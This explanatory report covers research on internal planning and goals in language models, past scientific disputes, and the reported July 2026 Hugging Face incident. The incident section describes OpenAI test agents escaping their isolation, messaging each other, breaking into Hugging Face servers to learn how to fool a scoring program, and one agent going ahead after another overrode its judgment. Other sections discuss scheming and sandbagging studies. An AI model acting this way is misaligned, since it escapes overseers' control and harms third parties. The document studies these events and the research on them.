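Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, defined planning differently. They asked how far ahead a model's activity carries information about its output, and whether it retains information about valid answers the model doesn't give. They measured how much information different parts of the activity share, partly because they distrust probes. The distance depended on the task, and the models did retain information about correct answers they hadn't used. But the study didn't intervene on the models' activity, so Nainani and colleagues wouldn't count these results as planning.

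### Two answers for the same family of models

Two studies from early 2026 seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called internal planning "a universal mechanism". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that even the largest seldom planned far ahead. Both studies included models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference.

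Hanna and Ameisen first tested models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. When the researchers switched off its "accountant" features, "an" became less likely. When they amplified the corresponding features in the four- and eight-billion-parameter models, these often corrected their mistakes, so they seem to have had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

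Rhymes were harder. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and the researchers could switch it to a different rhyme about 40% of the time by intervening at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words had. The model had information about the rhyme's sound but didn't use it to choose the words that came before the rhyme.

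Maar and colleagues used a simpler intervention. They took the average difference between a model's activity on lines ending in one sound and lines ending in another, and added it to the model's activity at the end of the first line. The rhyme usually changed to match. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete the rest. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have pointed towards it. In a separate test with questions, pushing a model towards a different noun also changed the "a" or "an" before it, in all 23 models.

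Much of the conflict is about how much planning is enough. Maar and colleagues count an effect that is reliably above chance as planning, while Hanna and Ameisen want to see the model write a line that suits its rhyme. Maar and colleagues also found weaker effects in smaller models and regard their results as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's. The two teams agree on a good deal, but someone who read only the titles and abstracts could easily conclude that the field had made no progress.

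### Information that a model has but does not use

Intervening on the last word of the first line has another problem. That word sets the rhyme, so changing its representation is much like changing the prompt. The model may simply look back at the word when it produces the rhyme. Activity at the line break is better evidence of a plan, because the line break has no sound of its own.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first used probes to test whether the coming rhyme was readable at the line break. It was readable in the larger models, and the signal grew with size in all three families tested. But in ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

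Ma and Rui then copied the activity at the line break from a run with a different rhyme into the original run. When they replaced the activity in every layer, the rhyme changed 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It changed at most 7% of the time in the other 13 models, and only 2% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In those models, information about the rhyme was present at the line break, but the rhyme still depended on the last word before it. Ma and Rui traced the Gemma-3-27B result to five small components that carry the rhyme from that last word to the line break. Maar and colleagues had also found that interventions at the line break had an effect in Gemma-3-27B and in an older nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

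Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for these interventions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between 67% and 7% is too large to be an accident of the sample, and it shows how misleading probes can be. The probes gave a clear signal at the line break in at least six of the 14 models, but only one of those models used the information. The probes therefore gave false alarms for at least five of the 13 models that didn't use it. If a test for dangerous goals had the same error rates, an alarming result would raise the sceptics' estimate in the worked example from 1% to less than 3%.

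*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that do some of their reasoning internally instead of in written words. Patterns in this internal activity can look like reasoning steps, but the effect of removing the steps depended on the task and the model. Most of the models got much worse at arithmetic, and one got better.

### From rhymes to stories

Planning a rhyme requires looking only a few words ahead, but people who worry about AI have much longer plans in mind. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied planning over a longer range by asking four recent open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, to write 500 stories each. Another language model picked out 23,355 important events in the stories and noted whether each changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world.

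At the end of each event, probes could predict the type of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. This could reflect planning several scenes ahead or clues in the story so far. A reader who has just seen two friends quarrel, for example, might expect a reconciliation. To separate the two explanations, Jung and colleagues trained other predictors on the text alone. The probes clearly beat these predictors only for the next event.

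They also tried to change the stories. In OLMo, a strong enough intervention raised or lowered the share of events about relationships, but it made the writing somewhat worse. The same method didn't work in a Gemma model, although upcoming events had been easiest to read in that model.

None of this refutes the older argument, which Maar and colleagues attribute to the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others, that a system which spends a fixed amount of time on each token can't do principled reasoning by itself. That argument is about working out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, such as moving crates around a warehouse, which is much harder than choosing "rabbit" six words early. Even planning action sequences may not be a single ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analyses models' answers on eight types of planning problem and finds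 that success depends on distinct abilities, so a model can be good at one type and poor at another.

### What research has settled, and how fast

Researchers have made quick progress on questions about a specific model, task and test. Within about a year of the first Othello paper, they knew that simple probes could read the board. Liu and colleagues explained the failure on orbits within about a year of Vafa's paper. The rhyme experiment began with one proprietary model in 2025. By the summer of 2026, outside researchers had tested more than 20 open models and distinguished the information the models represent from the information they use.

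Researchers have made much less progress on the broad questions. After four years of work on Othello, they can say exactly what these networks do with a board, but they still disagree about whether to call it a world model. More experiments of the same kind won't settle that, because the disagreement is about what the term means. Funders who want results should therefore fund research on narrow questions and be wary of proposals to find out whether language models "really" plan.

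Even a one-year study can take too long to be useful. In the worked example, such a study was worth nothing for the model the lab was about to release. The tools also arrive late. Hanna and Ameisen note that their kind of analysis is still rare for open models above eight billion parameters, because nobody has trained the auxiliary networks it needs. Ma and Rui's method doesn't require training such networks, so it may be more useful to a lab in a hurry, even though it reveals less.

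### From small models to current ones

Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old, and most of the open models in these experiments are smaller than the systems that labs worry about. How well the findings apply to those systems depends partly on whether the findings are positive or negative.

A negative finding in one model may not hold for a larger model in the same family. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break, the effect was 0% in the Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and 67% in the one with 27 billion. Researchers who tested only the two smaller models would have concluded that the Gemma family doesn't plan at the line break. The Llama result shows that a large model can also lack the mechanism, so researchers can't predict from size alone whether the next model will have it.

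Positive findings are a somewhat better guide to larger models than negative ones. If a small network can represent a game board or anticipate the word "accountant", a larger one of the same general design can presumably learn to do the same. But it may use a different mechanism, so a safeguard that detects plans at the line break in one model could miss them in another.

Training has also changed, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text always supplies the correct next word, even after a bad guess. In reinforcement learning, a model's mistakes affect what follows, so there may be more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models that had been trained to follow instructions. Nainani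 and colleagues found that instruction training seemed to improve planning that was already there. Without it, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

Many current models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Jung and colleagues switched this reasoning off in the two models that offered it, and the rhyme experiments didn't involve it. So we know little about how internal planning interacts with written plans in an agent that works for hours, the case that matters most for safety.

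### Results that would change minds

A sceptic about world models should reconsider if a large language model passes the inductive-bias test on several subjects without data designed to help it. Someone persuaded by Othello-GPT should reconsider if large models keep failing that test after repairs like Liu's, or if erasing the apparent world model doesn't change the models' answers.

The sceptics' view of planning would be hard to maintain if researchers could alter a current model's activity early in a long task and predictably change both a result many steps later and the steps that led to it. They would have to intervene somewhere other than on the words that posed the task, and the new steps would have to suit the new result. If researchers using the same method found no such effect in current models across many tasks, that would count against planning, provided that the method also detected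 the known case in Gemma-3-27B. Otherwise, the method might just be too weak to detect planning.

These tests also require intervening on a model's internal activity, which outsiders can't do with a proprietary system. A lab that wants the answer for its newest model therefore has to run the tests itself or give other researchers access.

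## How long disputes in other sciences lasted, and what was decided meanwhile

Researchers have argued about world models in language models for only a few years, too short a time to show how long such disputes usually last. Older disputes are a better guide. Climate scientists took about forty years to narrow their estimate of how much warming would follow from doubling carbon dioxide, and psychologists who taught sign language to apes mostly stopped before they agreed on what the apes had learned. More recently, scientists have tried to settle disputes faster by getting rivals to work together.

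### Forty years of 1.5 to 4.5°C

**Climate sensitivity** is how much the Earth eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, but didn't say how likely the true figure was to lie in that range. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave the same range and said there was at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure lay within it.

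Much of the uncertainty comes from clouds. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if warming reduces them, the Earth warms further. Scientists can't run a planet-wide experiment to test the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, so they have to combine three kinds of indirect evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past.

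In 2020 Sherwood, Webb and colleagues explained in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* why none of the three kinds of evidence about climate sensitivity is enough alone. Twentieth-century warming could have been fairly weak even if sensitivity is high, and past climates changed for reasons other than carbon dioxide. Few scientists understand all three kinds of evidence well. Researchers had also defined climate sensitivity in several ways, so some of their estimates conflicted only because they were measuring different things.

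Sherwood and colleagues therefore used one definition of climate sensitivity throughout. For each of the three kinds of evidence, they asked what would have to be true for sensitivity to be very low or very high. A figure below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. The strongest evidence against a figure above 4.5°C was how much the Earth had cooled in the last ice age. Combining all the evidence, they found a 66% chance that sensitivity was between 2.6 and 3.9°C.

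They could narrow the range because the three kinds of evidence agreed and seemed largely independent. Averaging three equally precise estimates with unrelated errors cuts the typical error by about 42%. That gain disappears if the estimates all share the same error, as it does with experts who have read the same papers.

The new range is less than half as wide as the one from 1979. But when Sherwood and colleagues varied their assumptions, the results ran from 2.3 to 4.5°C, which is only about a quarter narrower than the 1979 range, with all of the narrowing at the low end.

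The IPCC reached a similar conclusion in 2021, with a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Some researchers still disagree. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis reanalysed much of the same evidence with different statistical methods and data, and got about 2.2°C. A year later James Hansen and colleagues, who relied heavily on ice-age climates, got 4.8°C.

### What governments did without the answer

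Governments acted while the range was still wide. In the 1992 climate convention, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and, in 2015, the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. Global emissions still rose for most of this period.

Some decisions needed a number. US agencies use the "social cost of carbon", an estimate of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, to judge whether a regulation is worthwhile. In 2010 a government working group based it on a range of climate sensitivities centred on 3°C. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the group kept this assumption in 2013 and 2015 despite at least 14 new studies with lower estimates.

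The working group asked the US National Academies whether to make a quick update (Curry, 2016, *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon*). The Academies advised against changing this assumption alone. That turned out well, since most climate scientists still favour a figure near 3°C, and an update based on those 14 studies would have moved the government away from it. The group may have been lucky, but its experience is still a reason for a lab to wait for a review of all the evidence before it relaxes a safeguard, even if several new papers reach the same conclusion.

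Uncertainty was not a good reason to delay action on climate change. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range for the warming caused by doubling CO2, from 2°C in its 2007 report to 1.5°C, and stopped giving a best estimate. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser argue that both changes may well have been bad news. The lower figure seems reassuring, but a wider range can mean more expected damage, because damage probably grows faster than temperature. If damage grows with the square of the warming, a certain 3°C does 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 2°C or 4°C does 10 on average.

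The economist Chris Hope estimated that roughly halving the uncertainty about a related measure, the transient climate response, would be worth $10 trillion, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015). The transient climate response is how much the Earth has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles if it rises by 1% a year. Hope used a computer model of the climate and the economy to find the best path for the world's emissions, first with the existing uncertainty and then with about half of it.

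The information was worth about $10.3 trillion if it arrived in time to change emissions in 2020, and $9.7 trillion if it arrived by 2030. The ten-year delay reduced its value by only about 6%, because most of the decisions it could improve came later.

Hope assumed that the whole world would choose the best possible emissions once it had the information. Cooke (2015), which estimates the value of better climate satellites, similarly assumes that governments would change their policies if they learned that the Earth was warming quickly. But the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and ordered another withdrawal in January 2025, each time after a change of president. Information has no value to a government that would act the same way whatever it learned, so the $10 trillion is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

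### Washoe and Nim

In 1966 the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising an infant chimpanzee named Washoe and teaching her American Sign Language. Within a few years she used more than 100 signs. When she saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to be a phrase she had made up. Francine Patterson, who taught signs to a gorilla named Koko, said in 1978 that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man".

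Herbert Terrace of Columbia University hoped to prove the same thing. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky after the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that only humans have an inborn capacity for grammar. Nim learned 125 signs. Over about a year and a half, his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs.

At first these combinations looked like grammar. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) reports that Nim signed phrases such as "tickle me", with the verb first, 788 times and used the reverse order only 158 times. To check whether he simply had a habit of putting some signs first and others second, the researchers predicted how often each pair would occur if he did. The predictions had almost no relation to what he signed.

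Nim's researchers changed their minds after studying three and a half hours of video. His teachers had often made the same signs just before he did, and neither they nor expert observers had noticed. Of Nim's utterances that directly followed a teacher's, 39% repeated some or all of the teacher's signs and added nothing, compared with 18% for children at a similar stage. He built on what the teacher had signed only 7% of the time, while the children did so 21% of the time. His average utterance stayed at about 1.6 signs, and his longest, at 16 signs, was mostly a repeated demand for an orange.

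Terrace and colleagues then watched films of the other apes. In one film, all 35 of Washoe's combinations followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. The researchers also had a simpler explanation for "water bird". Someone had asked Washoe what she saw, and she may have named the water and then the bird.

Supporters of the research replied that Nim was a poor test. He had about 40 teachers, few of whom signed well. A psychologist who studied under the Gardners points out in *Meet Tatu and Loulis* (Kovac, 2026) that Nim spent hours being drilled in spare rooms, whereas the Gardners' chimpanzees played and talked with their caregivers. Deaf signers also repeat signs for emphasis, so repetition doesn't show that an utterance has no structure. A chimpanzee named Loulis learned signs from Washoe while the researchers avoided signing in front of him.

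### How the ape research ended

These replies might have led to better experiments, but the argument became personal. The organisers of a 1980 conference in New York compared the ape studies to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. They also invited a magician to show how easily people fool themselves. One organiser told reporters that every experiment was fraud, self-deception or Terrace's work. Government agencies soon withdrew their funding. According to *Hanging from the Language Tree* (Rodriguez, 2009), other researchers had feared that Terrace's article would have this effect.

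Most researchers moved on to other questions, such as how animals understand numbers and categories. The few who continued had some striking results. A bonobo named Kanzi picked up a system of printed symbols by watching his adoptive mother's lessons. *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?*, from the newsletter linguisticdiscovery, describes a test in which Kanzi and a two-year-old girl each heard 660 unusual spoken instructions. Kanzi followed 74% correctly and the girl 65%.

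Kanzi died in March 2025. A psychologist who had worked with him told Science News that the whole field had ended with his death (*A 'talking' ape's death signals the end of an era*). By then many scientists also doubted it was right to raise apes this way. Nim, for example, had passed through biomedical laboratories after Terrace's project ended.

The two sides never agreed. Terrace's view hardened, and in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* he holds that chimpanzees can't learn even words. A defender of the research writes in Philosophy Now that Washoe and her family did use language. Critics wanted evidence of grammar, while many supporters thought using signs meaningfully was enough. In 1974, one of Washoe's teachers complained that people seemed to define language as whatever apes lacked.

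The video did settle the narrower question of how much Nim's teachers had prompted him. The most important decision about chimpanzees did not require an answer to the language question. By 2015 the US National Institutes of Health had stopped supporting biomedical research on them, after a long campaign about their suffering in laboratories.

### Ape language and AI scheming

**Scheming** is when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming has repeated some of the mistakes of the ape studies. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously, and they don't consider scheming unlikely in future systems.

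Their first complaint is that researchers rely too much on anecdotes. In one well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. As with "water bird", the story sounds less impressive when you know what the humans did.

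Many studies also lack a good comparison. In one, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the model may just have been following instructions. Other studies give a model two conflicting goals and find that it sometimes pursues the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such a test with a harmless story, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent there, the original result may have little to do with avoiding shutdown.

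Summerfield and colleagues also object that the field has no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and that researchers too readily describe models as if they had human minds. For example, one study found that models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an image-recognition program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones, an ability that wouldn't show that the program knows whether its own computer is indoors.

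In *AI #125*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a reply from Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk, who pointed out that scientists had made errors about apes in both directions, since they had badly underestimated chimpanzees for a long time. Mowshowitz added that most people who dismiss the dangers of AI also liken it too closely to humans, wrongly assuming that future systems will resemble people in various ways.

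Collier's reply is fair, but it doesn't excuse a study without a control, because a good comparison can show that researchers have missed an ability as well as that they have imagined one. Summerfield and colleagues raise a better objection themselves. A chimpanzee's abilities stay much the same from year to year, but AI models improve every few months, so a study that takes a year to do properly may describe a model that few people still use. They accept this, but think researchers have gone too far in favouring speed.

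They also consider the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be so catastrophic. They reply that people should judge the evidence without regard to the stakes. That is right about what a lab should believe, but the lab can still consider the stakes when it decides what to do, without exaggerating the evidence. In the worked example, a lab that finds the evidence weak and puts the chance of dangerous goals at 20% should still choose "layered safeguards", which have the lowest expected loss at that figure.

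In the ape dispute, funders withdrew just as researchers had learned what a good experiment would need, such as full recordings and fluent signers. If the first studies of scheming turn out to be flawed, that is a reason to fund better ones.

### Twenty-two people argue about AI

In an **adversarial collaboration**, people who disagree work together to find out why, or work on a test that could show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one about AI in April and May 2023. In a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had forecast threats to humanity. The experts were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters, and the institute wanted to know why.

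The project recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material, discussed it with the other side, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant about 30.

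| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

"Catastrophe" here meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. The worried side changed its views a little, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the other side's arguments. The institute concluded that lack of effort and misunderstanding probably did not explain the gap. The two sides also had fairly similar forecasts for the next few years, so they would not have expected early events to settle the dispute.

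The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the most useful questions participants found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides, roughly 20 percentage points, by about one point. A lab that wanted the two sides to agree would need answers to many such questions.

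The two sides were much closer about the distant future, as 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also points out. The typical sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the typical worried participant saw a 40% chance. These outcomes include more than the catastrophes in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the sceptics clearly did not regard AI as harmless. They expected change to come more slowly, and many thought such an unusual claim needed stronger evidence.

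*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports the results in the journal Risk Analysis. The project had only 22 participants, so the exact figures don't mean much, and it took place before today's AI agents existed. Still, the participants had more time, more money and better moderators than a lab that hopes to settle the matter in a meeting.

### Two theories of consciousness

Scientists who study consciousness have tried a more demanding kind of collaboration, in which rivals agree on an experiment and write down their predictions before anyone collects the data. The best-known test compared global neuronal workspace theory with integrated information theory. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing an important part. According to integrated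 information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network's parts affect one another, and it is probably located mainly towards the back of the brain.

Supporters of both theories began planning the test around 2018 with researchers who favoured neither. The Cogitate Consortium ran the experiments, showing 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recording their brain activity with three different methods. It published the results in Nature in 2025.

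The workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found little sign of the second burst. The other side had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active, and synchronised with one another, for as long as the picture was visible. Some areas stayed active, but the researchers did not find lasting synchronisation.

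Both theories had therefore failed an important test that their own supporters had helped to design, but neither group gave up. They could argue that the missing activity was too weak to measure, or that the prediction had never been central to the theory. The early results, announced in 2023, led to a new quarrel when more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

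The test was still useful. Defenders of either theory now have to explain specific results that their theory predicted wrongly, and other scientists can use the data. But a lab shouldn't expect a single test to make one camp abandon its theory, even if both camps helped design the test. The lab would do better to get both camps to accept an "if-then" plan, since the sceptics could then accept the safeguards while keeping their theory.

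### What ended the disputes and what kept them going

| Dispute | What brought progress | What prevented agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | Better understanding of clouds, and a careful way to combine the evidence | No direct experiment, and several definitions of the same term |
| Ape language | Video of the teachers as well as the ape | No agreed definition of language, then a loss of funding |
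| AI catastrophe by 2100 | Questions that will have answers by 2030 | Different expectations about the longer run, and different standards of evidence |
| Theories of consciousness | Predictions that both sides fixed in advance | Each side could keep its theory after a prediction failed |

Better observations helped most when both sides already agreed on what they were measuring. Climate scientists argued for decades, but they were all trying to estimate the same quantity, in degrees. Likewise, Terrace's video quickly affected the debate over whether trainers were prompting the apes, because anyone could watch it and count the signs, but it had much less effect on the debate over whether apes have language. Experiments on world models and planning in AI have followed the same pattern so far.

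Agreeing on definitions doesn't always settle a dispute. The argument over low-dose radiation has lasted because a conclusive study would need millions of people. AI labs have one advantage, which is that they can copy a model and run it thousands of times under slightly different conditions. Nobody can do that with a chimpanzee or a planet.

A dispute can also end without an answer. The money for ape language research ran out before anyone answered the main question. By 1990, someone who looked only at the number of active researchers might have thought the critics had won. If interest in some danger from AI fades, a lab should check whether researchers found evidence against it or stopped looking.

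These disputes are a biased sample, because all of them are well known partly for lasting so long or ending so badly. Scientists settle many others quickly, and most people never hear of them. One short dispute began in September 2011, when physicists reported particles that seemed to travel faster than light. About five months later they announced that they had found a loose cable in their equipment, and the dispute was settled by the summer of 2012.

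People also choose examples that suit their argument. Summerfield and colleagues compare AI to a field in which enthusiasts claimed too much. Someone worried about AI could instead choose stomach ulcers, where most doctors overlooked the bacterium responsible. To find out how long disputes usually last, a researcher would have to list them as they begin and follow every one, including those later forgotten.

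## Would the answer change what a lab does? The dispute over whether models have goals

Experts may disagree about whether language models have goals for as long as they have disagreed about whether apes have language. This is a problem for a lab only where the answer would change what it does. In the worked example the answer matters a great deal, because the lab makes a single decision and its losses depend on whether the model has dangerous lasting goals, but real labs make many decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and we can use the argument that followed to check, one by one, whether the answer would change those decisions.

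### Measuring effort

An agent that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, defined goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is

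goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model would reach 17 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure the blocks. It actually reaches 16.5 cm, which is 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A score of 1 would mean that the model did as well as its ability allowed, which could still be a poor result.

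The 17 cm is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a model would do if it used all its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing each ability separately. Their simulated blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and every measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. The researchers first asked a model only to estimate one block's height, then used its typical errors to simulate how good a tower it should be able to build.

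In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A harder version made a fifth of the model's moves go wrong at random and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. The models ranked roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it", but still not as well as it could have.

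This measure can't detect a goal the model wasn't given. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score could mean the model pursues the given goal weakly or pursues another one strongly. The score also depends only on results, so a model that reached the best result by cheating would score as highly goal-directed. The tests used one simple environment and left out models that reason at length before they answer, because those models often made up the environment's replies.

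### Looking for the goal inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment that combined behavioural tests with probes of a model's internals. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. But rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on quirks of a particular layout.

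When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, an attraction to keys left over from training competed with the model's instructions, which is a tiny, harmless case of what worries people about lasting goals.

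The probes could decode a rough map of the grid from the model's activity before it started reasoning in words. They identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed both the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, which helps to explain the model's mistakes. A researcher who watched only the moves might have concluded that the model was only weakly pursuing its goal, when it may have been pursuing it with an inaccurate map.

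The probes also predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They got all of the next five moves right only 7% of the time, but guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time.

However, the researchers did not show that the model used the map the probes found. In preliminary experiments, changing the activity in one layer did not affect the moves, and they had to change every layer at once to affect them. The probes may have picked up information that the model has but doesn't use, as they did in several of the rhyme experiments.

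Neither study shows whether a lab's model has lasting goals. In both, the researchers set the goal, and each run ended when the task did. To find a lasting goal, they would have to give a model many unrelated tasks and look for something it pursued in all of them, even though doing so hurt its performance.

### Two ways to predict a machine

People often speak of a model's goals without claiming to know what is inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how this can be reasonable. The **intentional stance** treats a thing as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given them. Someone playing against a chess program can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so predict that it will protect its queen. The **design stance** predicts what a thing will do from how it was made and what it was made for. A programmer who knows that the program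 looks only four moves ahead can predict that it will fall into a trap five moves deep.

The player and the programmer don't contradict each other, and the player doesn't need to know whether the program represents winning anywhere in its code. A lab can likewise say that an agent is "trying to pass the test", and predict that it will try another method if the first is blocked, without deciding whether the agent represents that goal internally.

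Such predictions are less reliable in new conditions. The chess player can't tell from the program's play what it would do if connected to a bank account. Similarly, to predict whether an AI agent would go on pursuing anything after its task ended, a lab needs to know more about how the model works or how developers trained it.

In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio uses Dennett's distinction to criticise the AI industry. He finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but thinks people must then ask where the "trying" came from. He argues that those who stop at the first question shift accountability from the company that designed a machine to the machine. He also rejects the opposite extreme, because a program that can open applications and run code acts on the world whether or not it intends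 anything.

Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that people impose them from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He thinks AI systems could develop in that direction and already sees "tiny hints" of it. If Shea is right, the sceptics are correct that today's agents have no goals of their own, but an agent can still pursue someone else's goal with great persistence. In the summer of 2026, it became a practical question whether that should reassure anyone.

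### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see everything they could do. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own research network. An unreleased research model did most of this.

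Ajeya Cotra and other outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack (Cotra, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

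Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scoring program so that they could fool it. Cotra had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but they already had a method for working those out. They had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

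OpenAI found several causes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents seldom gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. In earlier training, some had received rewards after getting around broken tools in unintended ways. The agents also adopted one another's aims. One stopped because it judged an action unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and one called the group's actions "clearly unethical".

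People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, compiled a timeline from published reports. On May 26 an internal team noticed agents posting messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff decided the test could continue. After a more serious alarm on July 5, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The attack began on July 10. OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until July 20, and it found one last copy still running on July 29.

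### Rival readings

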